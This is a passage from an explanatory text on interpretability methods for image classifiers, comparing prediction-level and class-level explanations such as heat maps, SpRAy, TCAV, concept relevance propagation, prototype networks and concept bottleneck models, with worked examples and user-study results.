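Averaging heat maps across photographs can hide what a network uses, because pixels in the same position may show different things in each photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give an example from a deep network that recognises ships. Some of its heat maps mark the wheelhouse, and others mark the sails or the bow. When they averaged the maps, the brightest area was the centre of the image, which reflects where photographers tend to put ships rather than which parts of a ship the network uses.

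Adding up explanations therefore requires a vocabulary that means the same thing in every image. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes images in terms of shapes and sizes, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure. For each image, it scales the shapes' contributions so that their absolute values add up to about one. It then averages the positive and negative contributions separately over the class, so that they don't cancel out. A shape that contributes 0.4 in half the images and −0.4 in the other half would have an overall average of zero, but its separate averages of 0.2 and −0.2 show its influence.

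Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use named parts such as "eyes" and "mane" instead, which helped them detect a planted watermark on zebra photographs. They offer two ways to average a part's importance, either over only the images in which it appears or over all the images, counting a missing part as zero. The choice can reverse a ranking. The feeding trough that adds 8 to the goat score in a tenth of the photographs ranks above the horns by the first average and below them by the second. The buyer needs both averages to know how strongly the trough affects the score when it is present and how much it matters overall.

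Vasu and Mangannavar store explanations in a database that people can query in ordinary English, rather than giving a fixed summary. Each entry records a combination of objects that was enough for a network, here a VGG19, to recognise a scene such as a bedroom. A language model translates the user's question into a database query. One version, trained on 50,000 artificial examples, returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions, compared with 74.4% for a program that looked for fixed patterns of words.

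This would make class-level information much easier to reach. But the 95.2% measures how well the system finds the right records, not whether those records are faithful to the network. The system also can't show whether the network relies on snow to classify wolves unless the stored explanations include snow as an object. Once a company has chosen a shared vocabulary, a rule for combining explanations and a set of images, it has built a class-level method that takes prediction-level explanations as input.

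### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known case of this kind is a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a fault researchers found by reading individual heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had trained a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of small image patches, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, and only the Fisher vector classifier's heat map marked it.

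The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A single heat map had suggested the explanation, but the researchers needed the count of tags and the edited photographs to support a claim about the class.

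Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every photograph in a class and groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For the older classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

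SpRAy also uncovered a fault in the deep network. That network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of other photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The individual heat maps contained this information, but the team had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing it. They saw it only after SpRAy, a class-level method, sorted the maps.

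Sorting has its own weaknesses. Hinns and Martens argue that it groups maps more by the position of the bright area than by its meaning, so a watermark that appears in different places across images would end up in several groups. The horse result fits this criticism, since SpRAy put one kind of tag into two groups. Delzer and Bender found that the method also works poorly with complex features and with groups of very different sizes. The 10 wolf photographs without snow are one small group, and a real collection might contain far fewer such photographs.

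Other class-level methods start from the network instead of from heat maps. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and uses them to look for features that the network relies on but that rarely appear with the class in unbiased data. The method reported spurious features for "freight car" and "hummingbird", two of the classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found spurious features by hand. It doesn't require people to inspect images or heat maps, but it also doesn't explain why the network gave its answer for a particular photograph.

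### Choosing which explanations to show

Most people will look at only a few explanations, so the choice of photographs matters. If the park picks 10 of its 100 wolf photographs at random, there is a 33% chance that none comes from the group without snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a better way to choose. Their method first explains every example and records the importance $W_{ij}$ of feature $j$ in example $i$. It then gives each feature an overall importance,

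$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

and picks examples one at a time so that the features they show have the largest possible total importance. Features that the chosen examples already show earn nothing more.

For the wolf detector, suppose a feature's importance in a photograph is how much removing it lowers the score. Snow then has an overall importance of $\sqrt{90 \times 0.6} \approx 7.3$, and the muzzle has $\sqrt{10 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$. The method first picks a snowy photograph. A second snowy photograph would add nothing, so it then picks one of the 10 others. These two photographs show both features, whereas two random photographs would do so only 18% of the time. The pair doesn't show that snow decides nine times as many cases as the muzzle, so the park would also need that count.

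Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on text, where the word "church" is the same feature in every document. They asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on its own test set but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it had learned from details such as message headers. The other was 88.6% accurate on the test set and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. People saw each classifier's explanations for six documents and picked the better classifier more often when the method chose the documents than when they were chosen at random.

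"Why Should I Trust You?" leaves open how to compare the importance of superpixels across images. A superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the table of importances has no shared columns. The paper suggests comparing superpixels by properties such as colour. Choosing good single explanations therefore requires the same shared vocabulary as adding them up.

### What people conclude from a few heat maps

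Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled animals "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

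| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that people can sometimes learn about a class from a few individual explanations. But the conditions were favourable. One feature decided nearly every answer, the examples included both informative mistakes, and the students knew about spurious features. Nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

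In the captioned-image test by Kim and colleagues, people judging from heat maps did little better than guessing. Each participant did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of heat map. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were on a ten-point scale.

Participants were very confident about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Whenever one kind of heat map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not. In the husky experiment, the snow filled much of the background, but here the maps could mark parts of both the picture and the caption, and people had to judge which mattered more across the class. Kim and colleagues point out the same difficulty with cats. If the ears are brighter on one cat's map than on another's, it is unclear how important ears are for the class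 "cat". Four maps per task is a small number, and better maps might have helped, but more maps of this kind would have left people with the same judgement to make.

### Features that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a planted spurious feature. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing.

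Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

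Only the group given both a warning and a class-level method clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, explanations did make people more doubtful, lowering the median from 4 to 3, but people who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound classifier. Explanations help people confirm a suspicion more than form one. The husky experiment fits this better than it first appears to, because nearly half its students started with the right suspicion.

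Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test without participants. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. For the faulty network, they added a hospital's tag to all the training images of one age group. When they added the tag to other X-rays, this network put more than 85% of them in that group. They then compared its heat maps with those of a sound network on X-rays without the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for three other methods.

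Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of X-rays without the tag would not alert an engineer to the fault. A map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, just as a map of a wolf on bare ground can't mark snow. Guided Backpropagation is the clearest case, because its maps were nearly the same for the faulty network and the sound one. The other methods' maps did differ, but an engineer would have no sound network to compare with.

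Class-level methods also failed in some tests. TCAV detected the tag when the researchers included it in the list of concepts, but they could not tell the faulty network from the sound one using only the scores for the other concepts. TCAV missed a blurred background even when they included it in the list. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious features. An engineer who learns that something is wrong must still identify the feature and find out how many images it affects.

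### Which purposes need which kind

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Most practical purposes involve only one of these kinds of trust, though some need both kinds of explanation.

| Purpose | Explanation needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting one output | Prediction-level | A feature that usually decides the class may have played no part |
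| Acting on one diagnosis | Prediction-level | A doctor can disregard an answer that came from a hospital tag |
| Choosing a classifier to install | Class-level | The buyer cares about photographs that nobody has taken yet |
| Enforcing a ban on using a feature | Class-level | One acceptable prediction doesn't rule out the feature elsewhere |
| Learning what distinguishes a class | Class-level | A scientist wants a pattern, not the reason for one case |
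| Repairing a fault | Both | One mistake suggests the cause, and the class shows how far it extends |

The right explanation also depends on the audience. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that finds cancer in X-rays. An oncologist wants to hear that certain clumps of cells look lighter than the surrounding tissue, which suggests they are denser. A regulator needs a detailed account of how the model reaches its diagnoses in general. For patients, Gomes and colleagues suggest comparing X-rays labelled by the model with the same X-rays labelled by experts. That comparison may be reassuring, but it explains nothing under the working definition, because a network that relies on a hospital tag could agree with the experts on every X-ray from that hospital.

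Some people arguably need only one kind of explanation. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis has no use for a list of the features that matter across 10,000 other patients. If the hospital shows that a tag determined the diagnosis, the patient has a strong objection, even if the network classifies every other X-ray properly. A regulator who forbids the use of hospital tags needs to know how the network behaves across all X-rays. Evidence that removing the tag never changes a score would be enough, and the regulator would not have to read any heat maps.

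Producing one kind of explanation often requires evidence of the other. Telling the farmer that "rock" raised the goat score requires checking many images to confirm that the learned feature responds to rock and not to the colour grey. Telling the buyer that rock matters for goats requires removing the rock from individual photographs and measuring each score. The people who prepare explanations for the patient and the regulator have to do this work too, although the patient and the regulator don't have to see it.

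The working definition asks for both kinds of explanation, even if some purposes need only one, because it describes how interpretable a classifier is to an audience, and the same audience usually has more than one purpose. A doctor who wants to understand the network's prediction for today's X-ray will also want to know whether to use the network next month. Someone who needs only one kind can still make a narrower claim by filling in the scope slot, for example that the classifier is interpretable to radiologists *for single predictions*. Stating that limit should keep readers from taking a good heat map of a muzzle as evidence that the detector ignores snow.

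## Methods and models that give both kinds of explanation

A company could answer the farmer with a heat map and the buyer with a list of class features, but the two would be hard to compare because the heat map doesn't name features such as "rock" and the list doesn't describe this particular photograph. Several research groups have therefore looked for a single set of concepts that can explain both individual predictions and how the network recognizes a class in general. Some extract the concepts from a trained network, and others design the network to use them.

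### One score for an image and its class

Schrouff and colleagues proposed a score called integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) after finding that TCAV could give significant scores to a colour that a network ignored. Like TCAV, it needs a concept direction $v$ among a layer's activations, here of length one. It then applies the idea of integrated gradients along that direction. If $a$ stands for the layer's activations for a photograph, $a'$ for those of a baseline, and $h$ for the rest of the network up to the class output, the score for one image is

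$$\text{ICS}(a) = \bigl((a - a')\cdot v\bigr)\int_0^1 \nabla h\bigl(a' + t(a - a')\bigr)\cdot v \; dt$$

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the photograph contains than the baseline does. The integral is the average slope of the output along the concept direction on the way from one to the other. For a class, Schrouff and colleagues average the score over $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ICS}(a_i)$$

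If the baseline is the same photograph with only the concept reduced, the first formula simplifies to $h(a) - h(a')$, the drop in the output. For example, the small network scores goats by $\max(0, 2a - b)$, where $a$ is the amount of rock and $b$ the amount of fleece. Removing all the rock lowers the score by 4 in a photograph with 3 units of rock and 2 of fleece, by 2 in one with 1 unit of rock and no fleece, and by 0 in one without rock. The average drop across the three photographs is 2. The farmer gets the drop for one photograph and the buyer gets the average, and the two are comparable because they are on the same scale.

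Schrouff and colleagues made this comparison for zebras. In a close-up, "striped" contributed more than its average for the class, and "horse" contributed less than in a photograph taken from far away. For the class "basketball", concepts for perceived gender and race had TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91. Their integrated scores were no different from those of meaningless directions, while the ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is free of bias.

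The score still depends on the baseline, and the scores for several concepts needn't add up to the output. If two concepts had the same direction, each would get full credit for the same effect. Finding a good direction is also difficult in large networks. With few example pictures per concept, the scores could fall almost to zero, although adding flipped and recoloured copies helped in most layers.

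### The zebra study

To find out whether the scores help people, the same team ran a simulation test with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. Each participant looked at 40 images and predicted for each one whether a classifier's top class would be "zebra". Everyone received basic facts, such as the classifier's accuracy and examples of its training images. In the table, agreement shows how often participants made the same predictions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

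| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Class-level scores | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Class-level and prediction-level scores | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

No group saw prediction-level scores alone, so the study doesn't show what the class-level scores added. Some participants said they used the class-level scores to decide how much weight to give each prediction-level score. This suggests the class-level scores were of some use, but participants who saw only those scores did slightly worse than participants who saw no explanation. Schrouff and colleagues concede that questions about single images, many of them unusual, may be a poor test of class-level explanations.

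Participants may also have inferred the network's label from an image's scores. One image showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not label "zebra", and every concept score for it was zero. A participant could learn to answer "not zebra" whenever the scores were near zero, without learning what the network relies on. On the 11 images that the network got wrong according to the participants' own labels, the group with both kinds of score reached 0.74 and the other groups 0.68, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

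### The fewest concepts that settle an answer

An average can hide that different features determined the network's answers for different images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) avoid this by finding sets of concepts for each image and then counting the sets. Let $k$ be the network's answer for an image, $C$ the whole vocabulary of concepts, and $M(K)$ the network's answer with every concept outside the set $K$ erased from the activations.

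- A **sufficient set** $X$ keeps the answer whatever happens to the other concepts: $M(K) = k$ for every $K$ that contains $X$.
- A **removal set** $R$ changes the answer when the program erases it and keeps everything else: $M(C \setminus R) \neq k$.

Both kinds of set must also be minimal, which means that no smaller set inside them would do. The wolf detector, which takes the larger of its snow and muzzle values and needs at least 0.5, gives these results:

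| Photograph | Snow | Muzzle | Sufficient sets | Removal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 0.9 | 0.3 | {snow} | {snow} |
| Wolf on bare ground | 0 | 0.8 | {muzzle} | {muzzle} |
| Close-up in snow | 0.9 | 0.8 | {snow} or {muzzle} | {snow, muzzle} |

For the park's 100 test photographs, the count is 90 for {snow} and 10 for {muzzle}. These counts are a class-level explanation, and anyone can trace each one back to its photographs. In the last row, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so testing one concept at a time would miss their combined effect.

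Checking sufficiency in full is impractical. With 200 concepts, a program would have to try all $2^{199}$ combinations of the other 199 to find out whether a single concept is enough. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's answer from the original to a different one. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient with a single check, by erasing every concept outside the set and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

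The assumption can fail. Suppose a different detector adds 0.6 for a muzzle and 0.4 for snow, subtracts 0.3 for a collar, and again needs 0.5. A photograph with all three scores 0.7. The muzzle alone scores 0.6 and passes the quick check, but restoring the collar lowers the score to 0.3, so the muzzle was never sufficient. When Canizales and colleagues restored random concepts to the supposedly sufficient sets that applied to the most images, the network's answer stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the group of images. Removal sets are safer because their definition reduces to the quick check without this assumption, as the paper proves.

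The experiments covered five classifiers, including CLIP, on everyday photographs and satellite images. In the four groups of images that the paper examines most closely, five or fewer sets of concepts covered every image with at least one way of erasing concepts. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. Having so few sets keeps the report short, but a few common sets can easily cover all the images when each image has many valid ones. One search found about 1,600 removal sets per car photograph.

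Some of the sets are also odd. For CLIP, "fairy" alone and "coal" alone were among the most common explanations for satellite images of annual crops. The team obtained concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, so a direction may not match what people mean by the word. One of the erasure methods also leaves anything outside the vocabulary's directions untouched, so a set that seems sufficient under that method may be sufficient only together with something the vocabulary leaves out, such as a compression setting.

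### Following relevance through one unit

A network's own units can also provide the shared vocabulary. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from ordinary relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through every unit. Their version blocks all the units in a chosen layer except the ones under study:

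$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j & \text{if unit } j \text{ is under study} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution to unit $j$ from unit $i$ in the layer below, and $z_j$ is the sum of those contributions. The resulting heat map shows only the part of the score that passed through the chosen unit, and its values add up to that unit's share of the score. To show what the unit responds to, the researchers collect the images in which it contributed most to a class score, rather than those in which its activation was highest.

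The difference matters for units that respond to similar things. In one network, several units responded to buttons and keys, and would have looked like duplicates from their activations alone. On a picture of a remote control, two units for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and a unit for keyboard keys counted against it. For "laptop", the signs of these contributions were almost reversed.

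Achtibat and colleagues also used the method to trace a fault from one photograph to many classes. A heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. Several units responded to the watermark, and switching off the 20 most relevant ones showed that they helped the network recognise the safe but weren't essential. The team searched for other images in which one of these units mattered and found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, some of them too faint to notice easily. The same unit also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have made the network worse at recognising those classes.

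In a user study, each of five groups of 25 online workers saw one kind of explanation. The study used two networks, only one of which had learned to use a black border around an image. The workers had to decide whether the border had influenced the network.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
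| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is a clear advantage, but participants knew which feature to look for. They saw both the separate maps and the example images, so the study can't show which helped. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than guessing. Participants rated concept relevance propagation lowest for clarity.

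The method also produces too many maps to read. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) count about 8,000 for one image in a ResNet-34. They condense the 300 most relevant maps into ten by finding patterns that recur among them. They then match each condensed map to the units whose maps it resembles, and group similar condensed maps across a class. This gives each class at most seven features, each linked to particular photographs.

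For five bird species, the ten maps matched features marked by experts, such as a yellow belly, almost as well as all 300 maps did. But maps can match an expert's features without being faithful to the network. One group of maps for the cedar waxwing matched no marked feature, and Kondapaneni and colleagues justify the group by citing a bird guide's remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches. If the network does rely on branches, that is useful to know, but branches are a spurious feature.

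### Joining local and global features

Vision transformers make it harder to link a feature to a place in the image, because attention mixes information from distant patches. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) pairs the activations at each position with a map of the pixels that produced them, called an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). One learned feature in CLIP was active at seemingly arbitrary places. The pixel maps showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the feature probably represents "three".

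They tested three uses of these pairs:

- **Heat maps:** on a ResNet-50, their best score for faithfulness was 0.142, compared with 0.135 for the best rival. The maps also lay more fully on the object.
- **Learned features:** restoring the patches that the pixel maps ranked highest generally brought back a feature's activation faster than restoring the patches where the feature was most active.
- **Links between layers:** integrated gradients gave the best ranking of which earlier concepts support a later one, in tests on 100 images.

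The improvement in faithfulness is small, and the three parts of the explanation were tested separately. The heat maps came from convolutional networks, the learned features from a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, and the links from a different concept-extraction method on a ResNet-50. A buyer can't assume that the parts would work equally well together on a single classifier.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, do join the levels in one model. They train one sparse autoencoder on CLIP's summary of the whole image and another on its patches. A table of weights, called the bridge, then estimates each whole-image feature from the patch features:

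$$\hat z_{G} = \max\bigl(0,\; B\,\bar z_L + b\bigr)$$

Here $\bar z_L$ holds the patch features pooled over the image, $b$ holds a constant for each feature, and $B$ is the bridge, whose entries are mostly zero and never negative. The weights in $B$ are the same for every image, so a link from "crosswalk" to "street" applies to all images. Multiplying that link's weight by the strength of "crosswalk" in one photograph gives how much "crosswalk" contributes to that photograph's "street" feature.

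The bridge recovered the parts of 11 kinds of object, such as a bird's wing and tail, with a combined score for precision and completeness of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for counting which features occur together. This shows that the links make sense to people, but it doesn't show that CLIP computes "bird" from "wing".

A second experiment suppressed single patch features. Suppressing "snake body" on the snake lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. But the change reached the class score through the bridge, which Benou and Riklin Raviv had added, not through CLIP's own layers. The result is therefore good evidence about the new classifier that includes the bridge, but much weaker evidence about CLIP.

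### Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

The central idea of models built to be interpretable is to add parts to a network so that people can follow its answer. The two best-known kinds for images are prototype networks and concept bottleneck models.

A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), each class has several prototypes, and each prototype holds the activations of a patch from a training image. For a new photograph, the network calculates the squared distance $d_{jp}$ between prototype $j$ and the activations at each position $p$. It turns the best match into a similarity $s_j$ and adds up the weighted similarities:

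$$s_j = \max_p \log\frac{d_{jp} + 1}{d_{jp} + \epsilon}, \qquad S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The farmer can see which patch of the photograph matched which prototype, and how much the match added to the goat score. The buyer can look through all the goat prototypes and their weights. If one of them is a boulder, the buyer has a reason to worry before seeing a single mistake.

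A concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), first predicts a list of named concepts and then classifies from that list alone. If the last step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. A bottleneck model for goats might give these numbers:

| Concept | Weight for "goat" | Value in the farmer's photograph | Contribution | Average value in goat photographs | Average contribution |
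|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rock | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Fleece | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Horns matter most for goats in general, but rock caused the mistake with the sheep. The same weights give both explanations. People can also correct a value and recalculate the answer. For example, setting rock to 0 lowers the goat score for the farmer's photograph from 0.8 to −1.

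Many recent bottleneck models find their concepts without labels and name them afterwards. Benou and Riklin Raviv's classifier is one of these, since it puts a linear layer on top of its whole-image features. Because the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished network, built-in interpretability is harder to separate from post hoc explanation.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

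Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one that satisfies field-specific constraints that make it easier to understand. They object that post hoc explanations can mischaracterise a model and give it unwarranted authority.

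Their main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. They say the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race was important in the approximation, and wrongly concluded that race was important in the same way in COMPAS. They add that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a tiny decision tree with a couple of variables. Anyone could read the tree, so a court using it would need no approximation.

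Rudin and colleagues dispute the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. They argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that seeing a model's faults often leads to better accuracy. Benou and Riklin Raviv's results for images partly support this. On ImageNet, an ordinary linear layer on CLIP was 80.2% accurate, and nine bottleneck models on the same backbone ranged from 68.0% to 79.5%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the best bottleneck model reached 55.4%, compared with 55.1% for the linear layer. A bottleneck model can therefore be about as accurate as the linear layer, but only if the bottleneck is well designed.

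Researchers who work on post hoc methods defend them mainly on practical grounds. Achtibat and colleagues argue that built-in interpretability requires special architectures, labels or training, and doesn't help with the many ordinary networks already in use. Kondapaneni and colleagues add that explaining existing models leaves developers free to choose any design. These are good reasons to keep developing post hoc methods, but Rudin's objection still holds where the stakes are high, because a hospital that can replace its classifier with an equally accurate one that doctors can follow should do so.

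It is harder to say whether doctors can follow the explanation. COMPAS uses variables such as age and criminal history, which a judge already understands. A prototype network computes similarities from pixels, and a bottleneck model computes concepts from them, both using a deep network that nobody can read. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretability means something different for images, and recommend networks that let people see and understand intermediate steps. People can follow the last step of either model exactly, but they still have to find out what goes into it.

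### What prototypes and concepts really respond to

Two patches' activations can be much closer or further apart than the patches' appearance would suggest to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that deliberate changes to images, and even JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet's comparisons misleading. A doctor who saw two matching patches of lung might not realize that the network had matched them on compression artifacts rather than tissue.

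Bottleneck concepts have a similar problem. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post hoc methods to trace concepts back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. A model can learn to predict "horns" from the rock around the animal if horns and rock usually appear together. The farmer's table would then show a large contribution from horns without showing that the model had relied on the rock.

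Concept values can also carry information beyond the concept itself, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Suppose a model gives "horns" a value of 0.91 for horned animals on rock and 0.94 for those on grass. A person reads both as "has horns", but a flexible last step can use the difference to detect the background. Rounding every value to yes or no removes this difference, but it also discards the model's uncertainty about whether the animal has horns.

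One reply is to test what each part responds to. In *This Looks Like That, Because...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) changed properties such as colour and texture in an image and measured how far its similarity to a prototype fell. The doctor can then learn that two patches matched because of their texture, not their colour.

A better naming method can help when a program names the concepts afterwards. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that a feature for number plates may get the label "car" if the program compares the feature's activations with descriptions of whole images. They instead compare each image patch with the candidate words. In a survey of 32 people covering 15 features that the two methods named differently, participants preferred the names from the patch-based method.

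Both remedies are post hoc explanations of parts of a model that was supposed to make such explanations unnecessary. Rudin's argument still has force, because testing ten prototypes is far easier than searching a whole network for whatever might matter. But a buyer still has to run the tests, even though the model was designed to be interpretable. If the boulder prototype also matches grey walls, calling it "rock" would mislead both the buyer and the farmer.
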